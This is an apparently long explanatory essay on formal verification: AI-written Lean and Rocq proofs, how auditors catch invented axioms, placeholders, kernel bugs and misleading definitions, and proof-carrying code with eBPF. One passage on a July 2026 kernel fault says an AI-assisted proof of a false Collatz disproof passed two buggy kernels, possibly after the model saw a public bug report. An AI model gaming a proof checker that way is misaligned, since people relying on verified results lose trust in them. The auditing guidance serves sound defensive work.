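On a large scale, sorting the failures is a substantial part of the work. Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, built a tool that automatically set up 16,748 proof tasks, each to check whether a function could misuse memory or cause related errors on any input. An automatic checker proved 11,970 of them. The other 4,778 failed because of timeouts, unsupported features or missing models. Cook and colleagues also warn that when a function is marked unsafe in Rust, a failure may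 reveal a real error or only a missing assumption about how callers use it. For instance, the nanosecond field in the library's duration type must stay below one billion. Unless someone writes that rule down, the tool also tries larger values and may report failures that no well-behaved program could cause.

Proof attempts regularly expose real faults, sometimes before any code exists. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, developers working on the Monad blockchain report that they began modelling a rule about account balances in Rocq when they had only a design document. Within a few weeks, trying to prove that accounts could always pay their fees had exposed a fault in the design. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy parts of CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean and prove properties of the copies. This produced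 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

### Proof assistants and automatic solvers

Many verification tools do not use tactics. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a similar verifier for Rust. Such a tool computes a verification condition from the program and its specification, which is a formula whose truth implies that the program meets the specification. It then passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. For the braking car, the solver would search for values that satisfy *v*² ≤ 2*bd* before braking and violate it afterwards. If the solver establishes that there are none, the condition is true.

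When this works, nobody has to write a proof, but otherwise the programmer has to add hints. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists these hints as assertions, loop invariants and arguments that a loop terminates, and acknowledges that most developers have never learned the logic they require.

A solver handles only a restricted kind of mathematics, but it is fast and predictable within those limits. The Galois engineer mentions that Amazon runs one a billion times a day to check access rules for its S3 storage service. Solvers are less dependable on problems outside those limits. De Moura had created Z3, a widely used SMT solver, before he started Lean. According to the Lean developers, proofs of whole programs with Z3 were too brittle, because a minor edit to the code could break a proof that had worked before. Solver-based tools also require trusting more code. Dafny's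 trusted computing base includes the verifier and the solver, both large programs, whereas a proof assistant needs only its kernel to be correct.

Proof assistants and solver-based tools are converging. Lean has a tactic called `grind` that borrows techniques from SMT solvers but produces a proof object for the kernel to check. Researchers have also used Lean to build Velvet, a verifier in the style of Dafny. Velvet was about three times slower than Dafny, but after a move to a new framework it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. These results, which the Lean developers call preliminary, suggest that speed may soon no longer be a reason to prefer a solver.

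For now, Dafny or Verus is the better choice for ordinary code that changes often and mostly handles whole numbers and arrays. A proof assistant is better if the argument needs real mathematics, such as calculus or cryptography, if the proof concerns machine code, or if the people relying on the result don't trust whoever produced it. The choice between Lean, Rocq and Isabelle depends largely on what others have already proved in them. Lean's library, Mathlib, has more than 270,000 theorems, which helps with the mathematics of physical systems. Rocq has long been used to verify compilers, and Isabelle to verify the operating-system kernel seL4. The car's algebra is easy in any of the three.

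### What proofs used to cost

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most projects. CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct in Rocq, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to the Dafny article. The original verification of seL4, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 200,000 lines of proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about half a day of expert work per line of C. Both proofs also rest on assumptions about hardware and other parts they don't cover.

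Few organisations could fund this, and volunteers could not supply the rest of the work. Cook and colleagues offered rewards for verifying parts of Rust's standard library, which has about 34,000 functions. In sixteen months, contributors wrote 725 proof tasks by hand for the main tool, and the rate at which they added new specifications levelled off in October 2025.

At first, AI reduced the work of writing proofs unevenly. In 2025, the Galois engineer used Claude to formalise one of his old research papers in Lean. He completed about half of the plan and thought he would probably have been faster by hand. The agent's worst mistakes were conceptual, and he took a long time to find them. It wrote its misunderstandings into the comments and later relied on them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that a newer Claude model proved one stage of a compiler correct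 in February 2026. The proof was 7,800 lines long and took four days, while a comparable one had earlier taken the paper's author several months. The author wrote none of the code but had to explain the underlying reasoning when the model got stuck.

### From tests to proofs in 123 libraries

By October 2026, AI could do this for a large collection of existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The researchers wanted proof that the bugs were absent because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software.

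The researchers avoided much of the difficulty of writing specifications by starting from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned each test's expected outcome into a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

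The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No person could review this much, but the kernel can check all of it.

While attempting the proofs, Claude also found and repaired hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Because OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these libraries, these faults are strong evidence that the proofs cover more than the tests did. Where Claude had to repair the code first, the theorem applies to the repaired version and gives no guarantee to anyone still running the old one.

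The theorems also cover less than "123 verified libraries" suggests. They apply only to code that the entry points reach, and a library can satisfy them even if it decodes an image into the wrong picture, as long as it doesn't crash. The project went beyond such theorems for a few programs. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, and the researchers used Verus instead of Rocq for this new code.

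The model of the computer imposes other limits. It describes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor under a simplified Linux, so it does not cover errors that arise only when several threads interfere with one another. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but each proof applies to only one kind of processor, and most laptops and phones use x86 or Arm chips. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and specifications for those that Claude could not prove, so outsiders can recheck at least part of the work.

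Two later projects deal with more common processors. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a machine-checked proof about an entire x86 program running as a Linux process, including the standard C library built into it. He notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) deal with Arm. They used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. These properties go well beyond the absence of crashes and include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified code.

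### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem gives another indication of how large formal proofs can be. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a multi-year effort in 2024 to write it in Lean. In 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had completed a Lean proof in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Claude produced about six billion output tokens (word fragments) during the run.

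The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of all the theorem statements and their dependencies separate from the proofs. An agent could then use a theorem without reading its proof, much as a programmer uses a library function. People contributed only occasional instructions about which part to work on next. But Claude was following a known proof, so this is evidence more about the work of formalising a proof than about finding one.

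### The work left to people

The amount that people still have to read varies widely from one proof to another. For Fermat's Last Theorem it is very little, because the statement fits on one line, a program confirmed that it matches the version already in Mathlib, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. For Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues generated about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to read those 26,000 lines, which would fill roughly 500 printed pages, because an error in them could make the theorems meaningless. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked alone.

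Skipping this reading is risky. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files OpenAI released with its mathematical papers in October 2026 did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. The Galois engineer had a related problem with his own formalisation. He trusted the theorems because Lean had checked them, but most of the code was definitions, which he had not audited.

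Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe how an Anthropic engineer gave Claude a couple of short prompts to formalise one of the company's own software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them does not show that the rest of the code is correct.

AI can also help to check that a model is accurate. Andrews and Zhang's agents ran their Lean copy of each piece of Python and the original on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results before proving anything about it. A second agent then had to approve the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, about 16% of CPython. This is a good way to test a model of software, because running the original takes almost no time or effort. To check that a car really brakes at 4 m/s², though, engineers have to test it on the road, including on wet roads and with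 worn tyres.

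## Checking whether a machine-checked proof can be relied on

Suppose a supplier delivers a braking controller for the example car, along with thousands of lines of AI-written Lean and the claim that "Lean has verified that the car never hits the obstacle". The Lean code might not compile, the proof might depend on an invented axiom, the kernel might have a bug, or the theorem might not be about the car's real requirement. A buyer can look for all these faults without following the proof.

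Kevin Buzzard describes how to check whether a Lean proof can be relied on in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which he wrote after OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. He thinks such code is valuable evidence, but only after it has passed some tests. He reads the theorem's statement first, but reading it last usually takes less effort, because a computer does most of the work in the other steps and there is no point in studying the definitions behind a proof that doesn't compile.

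### Rebuilding the proof from source

The auditor first compiles the whole project on a separate machine, which makes Lean run every tactic again and send every proof to the kernel. This catches code that never worked. Rute (2025) pointed out in the Lean community's online chat that such code is common among amateur and AI-written proofs. The auditor should compile inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) because Lean code can run other commands during compilation, including ones that delete files.

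Checking a very large proof can require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A successful build is, by itself, little evidence that a proof can be relied on. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny presents seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is a prime number.

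### Axioms and placeholders

The next step is to list the axioms, which are the statements a proof uses without proving. For the braking theorem, the command is `#print axioms brake_preserves`. Lean's reference manual lists three standard axioms that are no cause for concern: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. They express ordinary mathematical principles, such as that one can pick an element from any nonempty collection. Almost any proof about real numbers uses them.

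Any other name in the list needs an explanation. An author could declare this axiom:

```
axiom room : ∀ b d v : ℝ, v^2 ≤ 2*b*d
```

The axiom states that the car always has room to stop, whatever its speed. This is false, because a speed of 1 and a gap of 0 would give 1 ≤ 0, and a false axiom makes it possible to prove anything. Rute does not rule out added axioms altogether. In an engineering proof, though, an assumption about the world, such as the strength of the brakes, is better written as a hypothesis of the theorem, where every reader will see it.

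The same list reveals placeholders. When a proof contains `sorry`, Lean gives a warning but still compiles the file, and the theorem depends on the axiom `sorryAx`. Checking the list is more reliable than searching the text for "sorry", because Lean also uses `sorryAx` for proofs that are incomplete in other ways. The list also reveals a gap in an imported file, even if the editor shows a tick beside the final theorem.

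A third possible entry is `Lean.trustCompiler`. It means that Lean ran a calculation in the proof as a compiled program, and the kernel accepted the result without checking it. The trusted computing base then includes Lean's compiler. According to the manual, this is generally acceptable inside a few well-tested tactics. However, external checkers can't recheck such proofs.

### Rechecking with another kernel

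Lean has a debugging option that switches off the kernel's check. One of Sonny's files uses it to prove 2 + 2 = 5, and the file compiles with no unexpected axioms listed. To catch this, the auditor uses a tool that runs the stored proofs through the kernel. A further check uses an independently written kernel, such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

| Fault in the file | Build | List of axioms | Replay in Lean's kernel | Check with nanoda |
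|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented axiom | Passes | Caught | Passes | Caught |
| Placeholder | Warning | Caught | Passes | Caught |
| Kernel check switched off | Passes | Passes | Caught | Caught |
| Number system containing only 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Redefined plus sign | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Faulty definition of "prime" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

nanoda catches the first two faults because Sonny allowed it to accept only the three standard axioms. No automatic check catches the last three, because those theorems are true as written. In a number system that contains only 0, for example, 2 + 2 and 5 are both 0.

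*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains how an author who controls the file can mislead even a careful reader. Lean code can change how Lean translates the source text into logic, so the theorem on the screen may not be the one that the kernel checked. To guard against this with Lean's *Comparator*, the auditor writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then builds the supplier's proof in a sandbox, replays it outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the auditor's statement. The manual recommends this only for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large rewards, but it also groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones. The extra work seems well worth it for a proof about a car's brakes.

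These checks still assume that Lean's logic is consistent. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, finds reassurance in a 1997 paper by B. Werner, which showed how to translate a version of this logic into standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore lead to a contradiction in the extended set theory.

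### The kernel fault of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof was invalid, but the file contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

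De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel discarded part of one kind of definition without checking it. Someone could put a meaningless expression in that part and use it to prove a contradiction. An earlier stage of Lean rejects such expressions in ordinary code, but a program could bypass that stage by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

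nanoda did examine the discarded part. However, the old version had an unrelated bug, and the expression in the false proof happened to be one that this bug let through. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour later. The bug in nanoda had been fixed a week earlier.

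De Moura concludes that independent kernels are still worth using, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. An OpenAI researcher later used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them, which supports this conclusion. But another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean, in a part that its unfinished correctness proof did not yet cover. Its developer had copied the design of that part from the official kernel, which shows that two kernels protect against each other's mistakes only where they were developed separately.

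Other proof assistants have had similar faults. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions Isabelle among them. A false proof that a car brakes in time would surprise nobody, so it may not get the close examination that mathematicians would give any disproof of a famous conjecture. Auditors of safety proofs should therefore record which kernel versions they used and repeat the check after any kernel fix.

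### Reading the theorem and its definitions

Buzzard gives a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it, but nobody can prove it unless there is an error elsewhere. Mistakes that make a theorem false therefore tend to be caught when the proof fails, unlike mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

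Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made a mistake of the second kind. He used the version of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis required only that the sum of the two primes minus the even number be 0, rather than that the sum equal the even number. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the statement in every case, because 6 minus any number from 6 upwards is 0.

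All six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the right sum for only one, 6. The experiment shows that additional kernels can't detect such errors. We can't tell from it how often they occur by accident, because Karazoupis planted this one and Lean's manual documents this kind of subtraction.

The same mistake could ruin the car's proof. If an engineer stored positions as natural numbers, the gap *m* − *x* would never be negative. A car at 103 metres would be 3 metres past an obstacle at 100 metres, but Lean would calculate a gap of 0. The requirement *d* ≥ 0 would therefore hold for any controller, including one that never braked.

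Some statements depend on so many definitions that reading them takes a lot of work. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which around 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional groups in the list.

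He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for many errors. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition so broad that it lets in groups that don't belong on the list.

Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but not the paper's main result. This is true of some of OpenAI's files, although Xena notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but narrower result.

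### The formal proof and the written argument

Even if the formal theorem matches the paper's theorem, the two proofs may differ. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the theorem in OpenAI's paper, a smooth force can make the velocity of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit in finite time while the fluid's kinetic energy stays bounded. OpenAI also released a Lean proof. An auditor can compare the theorem statement in that proof with a separate Lean version of the problem in Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*.

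Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct but deny that it also verifies the written proof. In their example, the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, but a faulty written proof of this factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean checked only the new proof, so the result doesn't support the old one.

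They describe two such mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One concerns a lemma that bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function in terms of another function's derivatives. The paper's bound uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the second function, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves less. The other mismatch concerns the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The Lean proof uses a different method and reaches a different bound, which contains an extra quantity that measures how sharply the velocity varies. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, not just at almost every moment.

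Neither mismatch shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim otherwise. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. Its most obvious defence is that the repository's description refers to formalisations of the paper's "results", which need not include every step of the argument. Hales lists the Navier–Stokes result among formalised theorems, and nothing in the criticism is a reason to remove it.

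Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but I find this less worrying than it sounds.

This result is about the worst case, and comparing a particular lemma with its Lean version can be much easier. In the paper's demonstration, GPT-6 Astra Ultra identified each mismatch in just over three minutes once the researchers told it where to look.

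Whether the mismatch matters depends on what people want from the proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He would not say he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. A car buyer needs only the theorem, but an engineer who takes a braking threshold from the supplier's written explanation is relying on a number the machine may never have checked.

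### Auditing a proof about software

The same steps apply to software, but there is often far more to read. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) describes an audit at Succinct, the company that designed VEIL, a method for adding privacy to cryptographic proof systems. VEIL's security depended on about 30 pages of mathematics that nobody had yet peer-reviewed. Claude wrote the definitions, statements and proofs in Lean. The proofs needed little human attention, but people had to revise the definitions and statements dozens of times.

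A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but Dalal estimates that an auditor may have to read a thousand lines for a full cryptographic protocol. Those lines must describe the messages, what an attacker knows, and what counts as a successful attack.

Two kinds of error were easy to miss. Claude sometimes swapped "for every" and "there exists". For the car, "for every speed there is a gap long enough to stop in" is true, but "there is a gap long enough to stop in from every speed" is false. Claude also defined attackers who were too weak, because they did not remember everything a real attacker would have learned in earlier rounds. A theorem about a weak attacker can be true and pass every kernel check. The car's proof would have a similar fault if its model allowed the neural network to propose only gentle accelerations.

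Succinct found most of these errors only after building a page that displayed each English statement beside its Lean version. Dalal recommends building such a tool early, writing the definitions and statements by hand, and using the model only for the proofs. The process took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas formalising by hand often takes ten times as long. It also exposed an error in the paper itself, which claimed that one protocol revealed nothing to an honest participant when the protocol met only a slightly weaker standard. According to Dalal, the error made no difference in practice.

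An auditor can read less by starting from the final theorem and following only the definitions its statement uses, directly or through other definitions. The auditor can skip lemmas that appear only in the proof, since the kernel has checked them. The auditor should also look for assumptions declared earlier in the file, because Lean can add them to a theorem without repeating them beside it. Code that runs outside the proof still needs ordinary tests. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that fuzzing a verified compression library exposed a bug in Lean's own runtime.

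Worked cases help check the remaining definitions. For the car, with *b* = 4 m/s² and a speed of 10 m/s, `Safe` should be true at 15 metres from the obstacle and false at 12. It should also be false for a stationary car one metre past the obstacle. The definition in the braking theorem passes all three tests, and each result takes a line or two to prove in Lean.

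## Requiring software to arrive with a proof

An auditor has to read the theorem in a supplier's Lean file because the supplier wrote it and may have proved something too weak. Proof-carrying code avoids this because the recipient's computer derives the theorem from the program it receives. The supplier provides only the program and a proof.

Necula and Lee considered programs that run at full speed inside an operating-system kernel with access to its memory, which a faulty program could corrupt. A carmaker would face a similar risk if it let suppliers install small modules on the computer that controls the brakes.

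### The exchange between supplier and recipient

The recipient first publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a precondition, which states what the recipient promises will be true when it starts the program, such as which memory addresses the program may read. It can include a postcondition, which must hold when the program finishes. The policy also contains the logical rules that a proof may use and a procedure that computes a verification condition from any program.

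The supplier writes the program, runs the procedure on it, and looks for a proof of the resulting formula. The supplier then sends the machine code and the proof in one file. The recipient runs the same procedure on the machine code and checks whether the proof proves the resulting formula. If it does, the recipient runs the program without monitoring it. Since the check applies to machine code, the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier's compiler.

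Necula and Lee define safety with an imaginary processor. It behaves like the real one, except that it tests whether the policy permits each memory access before performing it, and halts if the policy does not. A program is safe if it never causes such a halt. The proof establishes that every test would succeed, so the program behaves identically on the real processor, which performs no tests.

### A verification condition for a braking table

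Suppose a supplier's module returns the gap the example car needs at its current speed. The carmaker stores the gaps in a table with 40 entries of 8 bytes each, one for each whole speed from 0 to 39 m/s. When the module starts, register r1 holds the address of the table and r2 holds the speed, a non-negative whole number. The module puts its result in r0. At 40 m/s or more, the result is 1,000 metres, which in practice makes the car brake.

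The policy allows the module to read the table and nothing else. If rd(*a*) means that the module may read address *a*, the precondition is that rd(r1 + 8*i*) holds for every whole number *i* from 0 to 39.

| Line | Instruction | Condition that must hold before the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r0 := 1000 | if r2 < 40, then rd(r1 + 8·r2) |
| 2 | if r2 ≥ 40, go to line 6 | if r2 < 40, then rd(r1 + 8·r2) |
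| 3 | r3 := 8·r2 | rd(r1 + 8·r2) |
| 4 | r3 := r1 + r3 | rd(r1 + r3) |
| 5 | r0 := memory[r3] | rd(r3) |
| 6 | return | true |

The procedure fills in the last column from the bottom up. This policy has no postcondition, so nothing needs to hold before line 6. Line 5 reads address r3, so the module must have permission to read it. Line 4 puts r1 + r3 into r3, so the procedure replaces r3 with r1 + r3 in the condition below. It treats line 3 the same way. At line 2, if the speed is 40 or more, the program jumps to line 6, which requires nothing. Otherwise it continues to line 3, whose condition must then hold. Line 1 changes only r0, which doesn't appear in the condition.

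The verification condition says that the precondition implies the condition before line 1, whatever the registers and memory contain:

(for every *i* from 0 to 39, rd(r1 + 8*i*)) → (if r2 < 40, then rd(r1 + 8·r2))

To prove it, the supplier takes *i* to be r2.

Most programs need longer proofs, mainly because of loops. If a module went through the whole table, the conditions at the top and bottom of the loop would each depend on the other. Someone has to break this circle with an invariant, such as that r3 always equals r1 + 8*i* for some *i* from 0 to 40. No algorithm finds a suitable invariant for every program. But once the supplier provides one, the recipient only has to check that it holds on entry, that each pass preserves it, and that it guarantees every read is allowed.

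### What happens to altered code

If an attacker intercepts the file and deletes line 2, the recipient's procedure produces a condition without "if r2 < 40". That condition is false, because at 40 m/s the module would read just past the end of the table, so no valid proof of it exists. The old proof was for a different formula, so the check fails. Editing the proof doesn't help the attacker either, because it must still be a valid proof of the formula that the recipient computes.

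Some changes do pass. If the attacker replaces 1000 with 0 in line 1, the verification condition stays the same and the old proof is still valid. The altered module obeys the policy because it reads only the table, but at 40 m/s it gives the car a required gap of zero.

A valid proof therefore guarantees only that the code meets the policy. The carmaker could add a postcondition that the answer in r0 must be at least the stopping distance, which is r2²/8 for the example car. The altered module would then fail. So would the original, because at 90 m/s the car needs 1,012.5 metres to stop, more than the 1,000 in line 1. For the original to pass, the carmaker would have to promise in the precondition that the speed stays below 90 m/s and that the table's entries are large enough. The proof would not show whether those promises are true of the car.

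### The packet filters of 1996

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and determine whether to pass it to an application. The policy allowed a filter to read the packet, to read and write 16 bytes of scratch memory, and to jump only forwards, which ruled out loops. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor.

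| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | File including proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP (ordinary internet) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, even after the researchers added some missing facts about arithmetic to their theorem prover. The checker was about five pages of C.

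They compared the filters with three alternatives: the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), software fault isolation, and the safe part of the programming language Modula-3. The tests used 200,000 packets recorded on a busy university network. BPF, then the standard approach, interpreted each filter step by step and checked every memory access, and was about ten times slower. Software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code, came closest, but the filters with proofs ran about 25% faster.

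The tenfold advantage over BPF comes from avoiding interpretation as well as checks. The 25% figure better measures the time saved by the proofs, because the researchers inserted the checks into the same hand-written code. Even this comparison is slightly uneven, since the isolated filters could read a whole 2,048-byte block instead of only the packet.

Checking the proof delays the program's start. The proof-carrying TCP filter ran faster than the alternatives, and made up for this delay after 1,200 packets against BPF, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took about half a minute.

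### Proving the rules as well

In the 1996 design, the recipient has to trust the five-page checker, the procedure that computes verification conditions, and the logical rules in the policy. The procedure has to describe the processor correctly, and every rule has to be true. Rules about machine arithmetic are easy to get wrong. Under one of Necula and Lee's rules, adding a number and then subtracting it again gives back the original. On a 64-bit processor, this holds only if the original is between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1, because arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. Without that restriction, a supplier could start from 2⁶⁴, add and subtract 0, and conclude that 2⁶⁴ = 0. The supplier could then use this contradiction to prove any program safe.

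In 2000, Andrew Appel and Amy Felty proposed a way to reduce what the recipient has to trust, and Appel called it foundational proof-carrying code. The recipient adopts only a general-purpose logic with ordinary arithmetic and uses it to define what each machine instruction does. Everything else needs a proof, including the rules that the earlier design assumed.

In the 1996 design, the policy's axioms could include a typing rule such as "if r1 is a table of 40 entries and *i* is less than 40, the program may read entry *i*". The foundational version defines "r1 is a table of 40 entries" to mean that every memory address r1 + 8*i*, with *i* from 0 to 39, is readable. The rule is then a theorem, and its proof would fail if the rule were wrong. The recipient still has to trust the policy, the description of the processor and the checker for the general logic.

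This approach requires much more proof. Somebody has to define every type in terms of memory and then prove every rule from those definitions. The definitions get much harder for data structures that contain pointers to one another. *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) describes a prototype, ExoBPF, that uses Lean to define how small programs run inside the Linux kernel and what makes them safe. It includes a program analyser written in Lean and a general proof that any program the analyser accepts is safe. That proof was 28 megabytes and took 7.5 seconds to check. The part specific to the example program added only 8 kilobytes but took another 1.3 seconds. A kernel could check the general proof once and reuse the result, but 1.3 seconds is still hundreds of times longer than the 1996 checks took on a 175 MHz processor.

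### Why few suppliers send proofs

Proof-carrying code won the best-paper award at its conference, yet hardly any software comes with a proof today. Necula and Lee named automating proof-writing as one of the most serious obstacles. Their filters had no loops and at most 47 instructions. For larger programs, suppliers would have had to find invariants, at a time when writing proofs required expensive experts.

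The recipient also has to maintain the shared safety policy. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for Linux from the Technical University of Munich, treats this policy as a central design problem. The policy must cover every instruction and every kernel function that a program can call, and it must change whenever they do.

Perhaps the most important reason is that recipients found ways to manage without proofs. Inserting checks into a program slows it somewhat but requires nothing from the supplier. The Linux kernel instead analyses each program itself before loading it, then translates it into machine code. This also requires only one check and leaves the program running at close to full speed, which removes much of the advantage that Necula and Lee measured.

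### The verifier built into Linux

The programs that Linux analyses in this way are written for eBPF, a descendant of the Berkeley Packet Filter. Companies use them to route network traffic and monitor their servers. The analyser, the eBPF verifier, follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the range of values each register could hold. It must establish that the program terminates and accesses only permitted memory.

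By 2021 the verifier had grown to about 10,000 lines of C, and Nelson and colleagues counted ten publicly listed vulnerabilities in that year alone. They also explain one from 2018, in which the verifier did two operations in the wrong order. A program shifted the number 2 left by 31 binary places, which gave 2³². It then took the lowest 32 bits, which were all zero, and shifted them right by 31 places, which gave 0. The verifier instead shifted 2³² right first, which gave 2, and then took the lowest 32 bits, which still gave 2. When the program next subtracted 2, the verifier calculated 0, but the real value was −2. An attacker could use this value as a position in an array and write to the memory in front of it.

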